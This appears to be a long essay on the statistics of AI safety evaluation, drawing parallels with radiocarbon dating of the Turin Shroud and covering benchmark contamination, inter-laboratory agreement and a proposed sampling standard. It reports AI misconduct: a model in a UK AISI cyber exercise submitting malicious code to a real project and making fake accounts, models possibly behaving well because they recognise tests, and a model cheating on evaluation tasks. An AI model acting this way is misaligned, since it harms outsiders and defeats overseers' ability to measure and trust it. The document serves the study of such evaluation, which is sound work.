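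These models chose the correct answer only 28–36% of the time, even though the answers were in their training data. Finding a question in the training data therefore does not show how much its presence raised the score. The gain also depends on how strongly the training was applied, so nobody can use Singh's figures to correct other models' scores.

Agents that search the web can find the answers during the test itself. OpenAI counts this as contamination in its advice to outside testers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on medical benchmarks. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of medical exam questions that many websites have copied.

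### Training on the same kind of question

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions of the same kind as those in the test, without using any of the test questions themselves. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" to distinguish it from a leak of test questions.

Singh and colleagues, who documented private testing on Chatbot Arena, measured the effect with a small Cohere model. They trained three copies for the same number of steps, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena conversations and the rest from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They ran the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of a Llama model of similar size. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with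 70% won 49.9%. If human voters would have agreed with GPT-4o, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 points under the Arena's scoring formula.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable, but the gain on ArenaHard may be partly real. ArenaHard consists of open requests rather than exam questions, and a model trained on people's requests may have become better at answering them. The higher score is a fair result if the target population is the requests that Arena visitors make, but it is a biased measure of general ability.

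Developers with access to recent Arena prompts also see some of the actual test questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems, each a real bug reported in a public Python project. The model receives the bug report and the code, and its fix must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

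One reason was faulty problems, not contamination. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests required a detail that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct repairs. This percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected the reviewed problems for being difficult for o3. But the roughly 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the 500-problem benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

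The other reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall some of the official repairs or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

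The two faults made each other worse. If a hidden test requires an unstated function name, a model that remembers the original repair can pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but that was missing from the problem description, along with the software release that had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have benefited in the same way, so some of the improvement may have been real, but the benchmark could no longer show how much.

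OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model that could recite a complete repair. Despite these findings, it later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Checks and what they miss

| Check | Sign of contamination | What it can miss |
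|---|---|---|
| Write new questions that match the old ones in kind and difficulty | The model does worse on the new ones | Gains from training on that kind of question, which raise both scores |
| Use only questions written after the model's training ended | The model does worse on questions from after that date | New questions that repeat old ones, and answers that an agent finds online |
| Put a canary string in every copy of the test | The model can reproduce the string | Copies of the questions without the string |
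| Ask the model to complete a question or recite an answer | The model supplies details that nobody gave it | Paraphrased copies, and answers that the model uses but does not recite |

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that lets developers filter test pages out of their training data, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. It protects the test only if developers run the filter and people who copy the questions also copy the string. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen a page from the test, but not necessarily the answers.

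New questions give the most direct estimate of how much contamination raised a score, if they are as hard as the old ones. Qin and colleagues compared two agents on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that familiarity with the original tasks had helped, but the alterations may also have made the tasks harder. A model trained before the original tasks came out could serve as a control. If it did equally well on both versions, difficulty would not explain the drops.

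The comparison also needs many questions. With 500 old questions and 500 new ones, and a true score of 80% on both, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. A tester could easily miss inflation of three or four points.

Questions written after one model's training ended can end up in the training data of later models, so some designers keep replacing them. *MMBench-Live* (2026) does this for models that interpret images. The difficulty may drift as the questions change, and testers have to rely on the model's developer for the date when training ended.

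Reciting a long question word for word is usually strong evidence that a model saw it in training. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, is an exception because it consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can often write the other. All four of Qin and colleagues' models recited 13–14% of it, including the two that recited almost nothing else, and the researchers did not count this as a leak. The absence of recitation is much weaker evidence that a model did not see the test in training.

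*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* mentions a cleverer way to detect contamination, in which the designer writes several acceptable answers to each question and marks only one as correct. If each question has two equally good answers and the designer picks the "correct" one at random, a model that solves every question should score about 50%. A score of 70% would suggest that the model had seen the answer key.

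### When contamination changes a conclusion

A leak raises a test score in the same way that later carbon changes a date. If a share c of the questions leaked and the model recalls all of their answers, then

observed score = c × 100% + (1 − c) × clean score

Half of the questions would have to leak to raise a model's score from a clean 60% to 80%. A leak of 5% would be enough to raise it from a clean 80% to 81%, which might put the model ahead of a rival. As with the Shroud, contamination explains a small gap more easily than a large one. But a small leak can greatly distort the score on a very hard test, just as a little modern carbon can greatly distort the date of very old bone. If a model can really solve only 2% of the questions, a leak of 5% raises its score to about 7% and more than triples its apparent ability.

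The equation gives the maximum effect of a leak of a given size, because models often forget leaked answers or would have answered correctly without them. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agent correctly answered over 95% of the MedMCQA questions whose answers it found online, and 84% of those for which its searches led to benchmark websites but not to the question or its answer. If the questions were equally hard, finding answers to a quarter of them raised the total score by only about 3 points. The largest inflation the study reports on any of its six benchmarks is 4%.

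Anthropic found an even smaller effect when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark. The model's *System Card* (2026) records 11 cases in which a team of agents reached an answer by an unintended route. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which would hardly matter to anyone choosing a model.

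The leaks that Qin and colleagues found could change which model ranks first. ERNIE had the highest average of the four base models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When they marked every recited question wrong, it fell to 68.6% and last place, while Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base fell only from 79.9% to 78.6%. Marking them all wrong is too harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of them unaided. It would keep its lead if it could have solved about 70% of the questions it lost credit for, and would fall behind Hy3 if it could have solved fewer than 60%. The true figure is unknown, and these thresholds account only for the leaks that the recitation test detected.

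Leaked test data can distort comparisons even between models that all trained on it. *MMBench-Live* cites controlled experiments in which even limited contamination inflated scores considerably, and inflated larger models' scores more.

### Leaked safety tests

Leaked test questions can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. If questions about making weapons leak into the training data, the model will seem to know more than it does, and the developer may adopt safeguards it did not need. If the harmful requests in a refusal test leak, the model may learn to refuse those requests and little else, which would make it look safer than it is.

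Some evidence of this comes from tests of guardrails, separate models that screen requests for harmful content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. The paper treats contamination as a possible cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder or of a different kind, so the drop does not show how much contamination contributed. Even so, a company that chose its guardrail from public test results would have expected much better protection against unfamiliar attacks than it got.

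AdvBench's 520 harmful requests are public, and a developer has good reason to train its model to refuse them. After that training, 520 refusals no longer support the rule-of-three limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. If the model memorised them all, the result sets no limit on how often it fails on other requests. The developer can still use these prompts to check that a known weakness has not returned, but estimating the failure rate requires prompts that are not in the training data and that the people training the model have not seen.

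## When laboratories agree and when they do not

A result seems more trustworthy once a second laboratory has obtained it, but how much more depends on what the two laboratories had in common. Repeatability is how closely results match when one laboratory repeatedly measures the same material in the same way. Reproducibility is how closely they match when different laboratories measure it. Accuracy is how close a result is to the truth. A laboratory can check its repeatability on its own, but to check its accuracy it needs a control sample or some other independent knowledge of the right answer.

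Suppose three laboratories test a language model on the same 2,000 English prompts. Each gets almost the same figure every time it runs the set, and their averages are 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2% harmful replies, so repeatability and reproducibility are both excellent. But if half of the model's users write in other languages, and 10% of the replies they get are harmful, the true rate is about 6%. All three estimates are about four percentage points too low, and a fourth laboratory using the same prompts would make the same error. Gove feared this kind of shared error for the Shroud, because every laboratory was to receive cloth from one place.

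### Radiocarbon comparisons since 1980

In an inter-laboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same material. Tree rings suit radiocarbon dating well because researchers can count them to find the year each one grew. *An inter-laboratory comparison of radiocarbon measurements in tree rings* (International Study Group, 1982) reports an early comparison in which 20 laboratories dated wood about 5,000 radiocarbon years old.

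That exercise exposed an error at the British Museum, whose dates from mid-1980 were on average about 200 years younger than the consensus. A smaller comparison in 1979 had found the museum's results consistent with those of other laboratories. The museum later tried to provide revised dates for about 470 archaeological samples. Repeat measurements in one laboratory can't reveal a constant shift like this, because they all contain it.

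Other comparisons in the 1980s gave worse results. Eighteen laboratories dated the same test sample and got ages spread fairly evenly from 490 ± 60 to 1,670 ± 70 years BP. Organisers began to calculate an error multiplier for each laboratory, the factor by which it would have to increase its stated errors to match the scatter in its results. *An Overview of Some Interlaboratory Studies* reports that fourteen laboratories in one comparison had multipliers above 1, and that chance was an unlikely explanation for seven of them.

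In a trial published in 1990, 38 laboratories dated samples of known age, and the organisers judged only seven laboratories' results satisfactory. The participants used both the older counting methods and accelerators. Among the five accelerator laboratories, most of the variation came from sampling and cleaning the material, not from counting the atoms. In an earlier trial, six laboratories produced 18 dates for three textiles, and the organisers blamed inadequate cleaning for the three outliers.

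*Carbon Dating*, an article in a newsletter about the Shroud, quotes New Scientist's report of a 1989 workshop on these comparisons. The report suggested that true errors might be two or three times as large as laboratories claimed. Doubling the stated errors would remove the laboratories' disagreement over the Shroud, but their results on the controls would then agree so closely that chance would produce such a match only about once in 80 tries.

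Marian Scott, a statistician at the University of Glasgow, and colleagues have since run a series of comparisons. *Learning from the wood samples in ICS, TIRI, FIRI, VIRI and SIRI*, by Scott, Cook and colleagues, reports that every round has included wood, much of it dated by its rings. Early rounds typically used blocks of 20 to 40 rings because most laboratories still needed large samples, but the latest round included single rings.

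*Preliminary results from Glasgow International Radiocarbon Intercomparison* (Scott, Naysmith and Dunbar, 2023) describes that round. More than 70 laboratories received samples in 2021, and 55 accelerator laboratories returned results by the deadline. The table shows five materials also used in earlier rounds. Ages are in years BP, and the last column gives the range containing the middle half of the results.

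| Material | Results | Earlier consensus | New average | Standard deviation | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulose from wood | 91 | 125 | 132 | 32 | 115–151 |
| Wood, 20 rings | 112 | 2,232 | 2,227 | 62 | 2,215–2,255 |
| Wood, 10 rings | 112 | 4,503 | 4,523 | 49 | 4,506–4,553 |
| Humic acid | 98 | 11,778 | 11,813 | 110 | 11,775–11,840 |
| The same humic acid, as a duplicate | 106 | 11,778 | 11,826 | 153 | 11,770–11,847 |

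This is a large improvement on the 1980s. Eighteen results spread evenly over 1,180 years would have a standard deviation of more than 350 years, compared with 49 years for medieval wood in the new round. However, the older sample was a notoriously bad case, and laboratories that missed the deadline may have been less reliable than those that met it. Laboratories have also changed their equipment since then, so the comparisons cannot explain all of the improvement, but they gave laboratories well-studied reference materials to measure alongside their routine work.

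Some results are still far from the consensus. Half of the dates for the 20-ring wood lie within a range of 40 years. If the dates followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 30 years, but it is 62 because a few are much too old or too young. Scott and colleagues also calculate a z-score for each result, which is its distance from the consensus divided by the laboratory's stated error. Most results had scores between −3 and 3, which they treat as acceptable. A laboratory that is 60 years out passes if it states an error of 25 years but fails if it states 15, so the score tests whether laboratories state their precision accurately as well as whether their dates are close. The report leaves out the scores of individual laboratories, so it has no figure to compare with the seven out of 38.

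A consensus can itself be slightly wrong. For three wood samples in the fourth international round, Scott et al. list the consensus of dozens of laboratories beside the best independent figure, the radiocarbon age expected from the tree rings. The consensus ages were 13, 14 and 17 years too old, three or four times their standard errors of 3 to 5 years. The expected ages also come from measurements, so they may account for part of the difference. An error of 15 years rarely matters to an archaeologist, but adding more laboratories would have made the average more precise without bringing it closer to the expected age.

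These exercises test laboratories on unusually uniform material, so that any disagreement must come from the laboratories. The organisers dissolve and remix the humic acid, and they cut some of the ancient wood into matchsticks that each contain the same 20 or 40 years of growth. A good score therefore shows that a laboratory can date the piece it receives, but not that one corner of a cloth is the same age as the rest.

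### Portable X-ray analysis of obsidian

Archaeologists disagree about whether a consistent instrument also has to be accurate. Obsidian is a volcanic glass that people made into blades. Each source usually has a distinctive mixture of trace elements, so an analyst can often tell which volcano a blade came from by measuring elements such as zirconium and rubidium. Handheld X-ray fluorescence analysers made this quick enough to do in a museum or at an excavation, and many archaeologists began using them with the manufacturer's calibration.

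Ellery Frahm defended this practice in a study of small obsidian fragments from the Near East, arguing that the measurements were valid if they identified the right source, even when the amounts for individual elements were somewhat off. Robert Speakman and Steven Shackley replied in 2013 that measurements that agree only with one another are not good enough. They called the result "silo science", because other laboratories cannot compare such figures with their own or add them to a common database. They wanted analysts to calibrate their instruments against recognised reference materials and publish the results. Frahm responded that sourcing is meant to answer archaeological questions, and that a method should be judged by whether it does so.

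An invented example shows where each side is right. Suppose an instrument reads zirconium 15% too high, and three volcanoes produce obsidian containing 100, 200 and 230 parts per million of zirconium. A blade from the second volcano will read 230. If the analyst has measured rocks from all three volcanoes on the same instrument, the rocks will read 115, 230 and 265, and the blade will match the correct volcano. If the analyst uses another laboratory's published figures instead, the blade will perfectly match the third volcano, which is the wrong one. Consistency is therefore enough when every comparison stays within one instrument and the reference collection includes the true source, but not when data from different instruments are combined.

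An AI company that uses a private test with an unusually strict scorer can compare this year's model with last year's, as long as the strictness affects both equally. But it can't compare a 4% failure rate on that test with a rival's 2% on a different test, or use the 4% to predict how often users will encounter failures.

### Matching rankings from WildChat and Petri

A stronger check is whether two quite different methods reach the same result. Sheahan and Carroll, whose forecasts from old WildChat conversations had mixed success, also used those conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. They had the models reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model generates long scenarios to provoke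 deception, sabotage and other serious misbehaviour.

Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and the two methods agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Moving one model two places in otherwise identical rankings would produce these figures. The agreement is surprising because WildChat's short, everyday chats have little in common with Petri's scenarios.

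Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the match and do not know which is correct. The first is that the models differ in a general tendency to behave well, which shows in both ordinary chats and high-stakes situations. If so, an inexpensive test on public chats would be informative about dangers it never directly tests. The second, more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. Both methods would then be measuring a model's general quality, and the match would be weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

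The cautious explanation needs fewer assumptions. Ten thousand everyday prompts give a model few chances to sabotage its overseers, so the WildChat ranking must reflect mainly ordinary faults. Both methods also showed a similar trend over time, and a shared trend alone can produce a high correlation. If each ranking correlated at 0.95 with release date and the two had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at about 0.90 with each other. Researchers could test which explanation is right by ranking the models on Petri's most serious failures alone and checking whether the order still matched the WildChat ranking.

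Another possible problem is that the judge, GPT-5.4, may rate replies from OpenAI's models too highly. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced it with a judge based on OpenAI's o3, only 5 of 105 pairs changed places, so the ranking depends little on which of these two judges is used. But both could favour OpenAI's style, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

### Companies and governments testing each other's models

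In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. They did not agree on common prompts, a common harness or a common scoring method, so the exercise was closer to two separate inspections than to a radiocarbon comparison, in which laboratories date the same material.

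The findings agreed in part. Anthropic judged o3 to be as well aligned as its own models or better, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved least often in OpenAI's tests for scheming. Anthropic's result is more persuasive because it favoured a competitor. OpenAI also found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions over a user's but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

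On questions designed to elicit invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Two laboratories could collect identical replies and still rank the models in opposite orders if they scored mistakes differently. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 20 right, while another answers 90 and gets 48 right. The second model scores higher, 48 to 20, if only correct answers count, but the first scores higher, 10 to 6, if each mistake cancels a correct answer.

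Government institutes that test AI systems have tried to keep more of the test conditions the same. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, including how each institute hosted the model, could change the results. Publishing the names of the model and benchmark is evidently not enough to let another team reproduce a score.

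For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages. They used the same models, original prompts and categories of harm throughout. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers did not always agree with the language model that scored the replies. Speakers of each language reviewed the replies in that language, so if Kiswahili replies received worse marks than French ones, the cause could be either the model or the reviewers. The Shroud tests had a similar problem, because a difference between results could come from either the sample's position or the laboratory. Having several reviewers mark the same translated replies would help to separate the model's effect from the reviewers'.

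A third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents that could leak private information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its organisers focused more on how to run such tests than on comparing the models. This was sensible, because institutes need to agree on a configuration before they can test the same thing.

### The same results with different explanations

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and created fake accounts to press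 for the code's approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the same incident on 23 October. The two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Their agreement about what the model did in those runs confirms that they read the records similarly, but it does not show how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

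In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 new simulated scenarios for AISI. Each gave a model a hacking challenge and a chance to attack someone unconnected with the challenge. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in their private reasoning when they did not.

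| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
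| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would be difficult. Its rate might rise in an easier environment.

Anthropic also found that its newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had behaved well because they recognised a test. Both causes could be at work, but they support different forecasts of what the models will do in real use.

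AISI had good reason for its doubt. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. How much of the improvement this could explain depends on how often a model suspects a test. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it is suspicious. If it is suspicious in 90% of runs, its overall rate of 0.3% means a rate of 3% in the others, which would still be a great improvement on 60%. For suspicion to explain the whole improvement, the model would have to be suspicious in 99.5% of runs, which is possible because it may not always state its suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues also lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models that would have helped them judge the other explanation.

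AISI's experiments on the original incident show how two laboratories could have reached opposite conclusions about Mythos 5's judgement if one had only questioned the model and the other had only watched it work. The researchers returned the model to the point just before its attack and edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

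### Shared, overlapping and independent samples

The value of agreement can be calculated if we separate two sources of error. Let s be the typical error from the choice of sample and l the typical error from a laboratory's own methods. If k laboratories have sample errors with a correlation of r, then

error of their average = √( s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k + l²/k )

typical scatter between laboratories = √( s²(1 − r) + l² )

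The value of r is 1 when all the laboratories use the same sample and 0 when each draws its own. The table applies the formulas to three laboratories, with a sample error of 10 percentage points and a laboratory error of 4.

| Samples | Scatter between laboratories | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (r = 1) | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| Overlapping (r = 0.5) | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Independent (r = 0) | 10.8 | 6.2 |

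When laboratories share a sample, their results agree most closely but their average is least accurate. Even the average of 100 laboratories would be off by 10 points, because the shared sample gives them all the same error. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that they measured the sample properly, but no evidence that the sample represents anything else. The organisers of a radiocarbon comparison want only evidence of proper measurement, since they choose material for which s is close to zero.

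Overlapping samples are common in AI testing and hard to recognise. Two institutes may write their own prompts but start from the same public benchmark, or use the same language model to invent scenarios. Agreement between their results is then weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were independent. Anyone who can estimate the overlap can adjust for it. For example, three laboratories with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 can be treated as about one and a half independent samples.

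Close agreement between independent samples is the strongest evidence, because sample errors would usually have made the results differ. Disagreement is useful too, because it gives a rough measure of s, which repeat tests on one sample cannot provide. But using independent samples does not remove an error that affects them all in the same direction. If Claude Opus 5.5 recognises invented scenarios as tests, ten institutes could each write 100 new ones, find no attacks, and still not know what the model would do in real work.

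## A sampling standard for safety evaluations

In 1988, the laboratories that dated the Turin Shroud each received a different section of a single strip, so nobody could tell whether differences in their results came from where the samples were cut or from the laboratories themselves. Di Lazzaro and colleagues have proposed a sampling plan that would avoid this problem if the Church ever allows another test. AI evaluators could use a similar plan, and the standard proposed below starts from it.

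### Sampling the Shroud again

Di Lazzaro and colleagues assume that any new samples would come from the edges of the cloth, where a cut is least visible. They would divide the perimeter into equal intervals and pick a random spot in each, keeping the spots a minimum distance apart. They might leave out corners or edges they suspected were more contaminated.

With six sites, the organisers would cut the sample from each site in half and send the halves to two of the three laboratories. Each of the three possible pairs of laboratories would share two sites. The organisers would assign sites to pairs at random and record exactly where every piece came from. The laboratories would produce twelve dates, the same number as in 1988.

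Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design, with the sites as blocks. It is incomplete because no site goes to all three laboratories, and balanced because every pair of laboratories shares the same number of sites. Both halves of a sample come from the same spot, so if Oxford dates its half as older than Arizona's at both of their shared sites, the laboratories are the likely cause. If two laboratories agree that one site is older than another, the likely cause is the cloth or its contamination. This design would still leave the middle of the cloth untested.

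### Three evaluators and six kinds of task

The AI version proposed here replaces the six sites with six kinds of task (strata) and the laboratories with three evaluators. Each pair of evaluators shares two strata, allocated at random. The table shows the percentage of one model's replies that each evaluator marked as harmful. The figures are invented.

| Kind of task | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
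|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 2% | 3% | – |
| Legal and financial advice | 4% | 5% | – |
| Coding | 3% | – | 5% |
| Fiction and role-play | 5% | – | 7% |
| Web research | – | 9% | 10% |
| Long agent tasks | – | 11% | 12% |
| Average | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

B's average failure rate is twice A's, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. On the two kinds of task they share, B's rates are only one point higher. The other 2.5 points arise because only B tested web research and agent tasks, where this model fails more often.

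Evaluator C gives a second comparison of A and B. C's figures are two points above A's on their shared tasks and one point above B's, so B should be one point above A, which matches the direct comparison. Real results would not match this closely, and the best estimate gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the indirect one. If the two differed by much more than would be expected by chance, the likely reason would be that some evaluators are strict on certain kinds of task and lenient on others.

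Small differences between evaluators are hard to measure. With 500 prompts for each of the twelve results, or 6,000 runs in all, the standard error of the difference between two evaluators would be about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the gap between A and B. AI evaluators can reduce this error by running the same prompts, which radiocarbon laboratories cannot do with their samples because testing uses them up. If both evaluators run the same 500 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. But the stratum then contains 500 different prompts instead of 1,000, so its own failure rate is less certain. Using some shared and some separate prompts would be a reasonable compromise.

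Statistical tools for analysing such results already exist. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in results and how difficult each item is. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that the mixed models often measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

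The design cannot detect an error that all three evaluators share, such as using a scoring model that misses a certain kind of deception. It also doesn't show why two evaluators differ, since the cause could be the prompts, the harness or the scorer. The two could check whether the scorer is a cause by exchanging transcripts, because any gap that remains when both score the same transcripts must come from the scoring. Each pair shares only two strata, so the design gives little information about whether a particular evaluator is lenient on a particular kind of task.

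All three evaluators should test all six strata if they have the time and budget. This takes 18 sets of runs instead of 12 and reduces the error in comparing evaluators by about 30%. The incomplete design is for when tasks are expensive or the evaluators have little time before a release.

### Nine requirements

Using several evaluators and strata protects against only some of the errors that can distort a safety evaluation, so the proposed standard has nine requirements. Several have precedents in published guidance, but the combination is new.

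1. **State the claim and the target population.** An evaluator might write, before testing, that fewer than one in 10,000 consumer conversations in the month after release will contain serious help with a crime. This prevents readers from applying the result to other uses and the evaluator from choosing a more flattering claim afterwards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the body formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before work on the model begins.

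2. **Publish the sampling frame and its exclusions.** Without this, readers will tend to assume that a test covered everything. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed specified which risks they left out. The standard would also require an estimate of how much real use falls outside the frame, since leaving out 1% of conversations is very different from leaving out 40%.

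3. **Sample at random within strata and report adversarial sets separately.** Random sampling prevents testers' preferences from affecting the failure rate, and weighting each stratum by its share of real use corrects for any oversampling. Attack results need a separate report because they depend on the attacker's effort. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, describes an experiment in which researchers sent ordinary harmful requests to Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful if any of 50 highly random replies was harmful. The success rate was 83%, about as high as for sophisticated jailbreaks. Evaluators should therefore state how many attempts they allowed.

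4. **Identify the exact checkpoint and configuration, or run a bridging test on the release.** This prevents an early checkpoint's results from standing in for those of the model people receive. Yu and colleagues recommend recording details such as the date of access and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files. If the model changes after testing, a proposed bridging test would run a random subset of the prompts on both versions. The developer should fix the largest acceptable change in advance and show that the real change is smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough. With 1,000 prompts on each version, the test would usually miss a rise in harmful replies from 3% to 4%.

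5. **Report every variant tested.** This lets readers allow for the luck involved in picking the best of many scores. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every submitted version's score permanently and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. Evaluators can also introduce this bias by trying many prompts or settings on one model, so the International Network asks them to record every setting they try and to keep the final test items separate from those used for tuning.

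6. **Include control models with known flaws.** A clean result may mean that the model is safe or that the evaluators are bad at finding problems. Control models help to distinguish the two.

7. **Check for contamination.** Evaluators should write some new items for every stratum and report the results on new and old items separately. Otherwise a model that has memorised the correct response to a public test may look safer than it is.

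8. **Release item-level results.** An average can hide mistakes that a reader of the individual results would notice. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and discounting those successes reduced the estimate to about six hours. Item-level results also let a company whose customers mostly ask about health reweight them to match its own use.

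9. **Compare forecasts with deployment.** The developer would publish a forecast with a margin of error before release and the observed rates after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. Without this comparison, a method could be wrong for every new model and nobody would find out. OpenAI's deployment simulations are a precedent, but the standard would require the comparison even when the results were embarrassing.

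The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. This split leaves too few items for the final test when failures are rare. If an evaluator has 1,000 prompts and keeps only 250 for the final test, finding no failures puts an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were used. An evaluator looking for rare failures should tune on a small set and keep most of the prompts for the final test.

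### Control models

A good control sample resembles the unknown in everything that could affect the measurement. The mummy linen that the laboratories dated in 1988 had a known age, but its history was very different from the Shroud's. Di Lazzaro and colleagues suggest the Holland cloth as a better control. Nuns sewed this backing onto the Shroud in 1534, and restorers removed it in 2002. It should date from the sixteenth century, and it was exposed for more than 460 years to much the same smoke, handling and preservatives as the Shroud. If a laboratory obtained a much later date for it, that would probably mean the cleaning method had left contamination behind.

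The nearest AI equivalent is a copy of the model under test with a planted flaw. For example, a developer could train a copy to reveal passwords in one conversation out of 200 whenever a user mentions an audit. The evaluators would receive this copy, a copy without the planted flaw, and the real model, all unlabeled. If they missed the planted flaw, their failure to find a similar one in the real model would be weak evidence that it had none.

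One such copy isn't enough to measure how good the evaluators are. If they find the flaws in nine of ten different copies, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Ten copies could expose a very poor evaluation but couldn't distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

Controls can also correct for mistakes in scoring. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula

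measured rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

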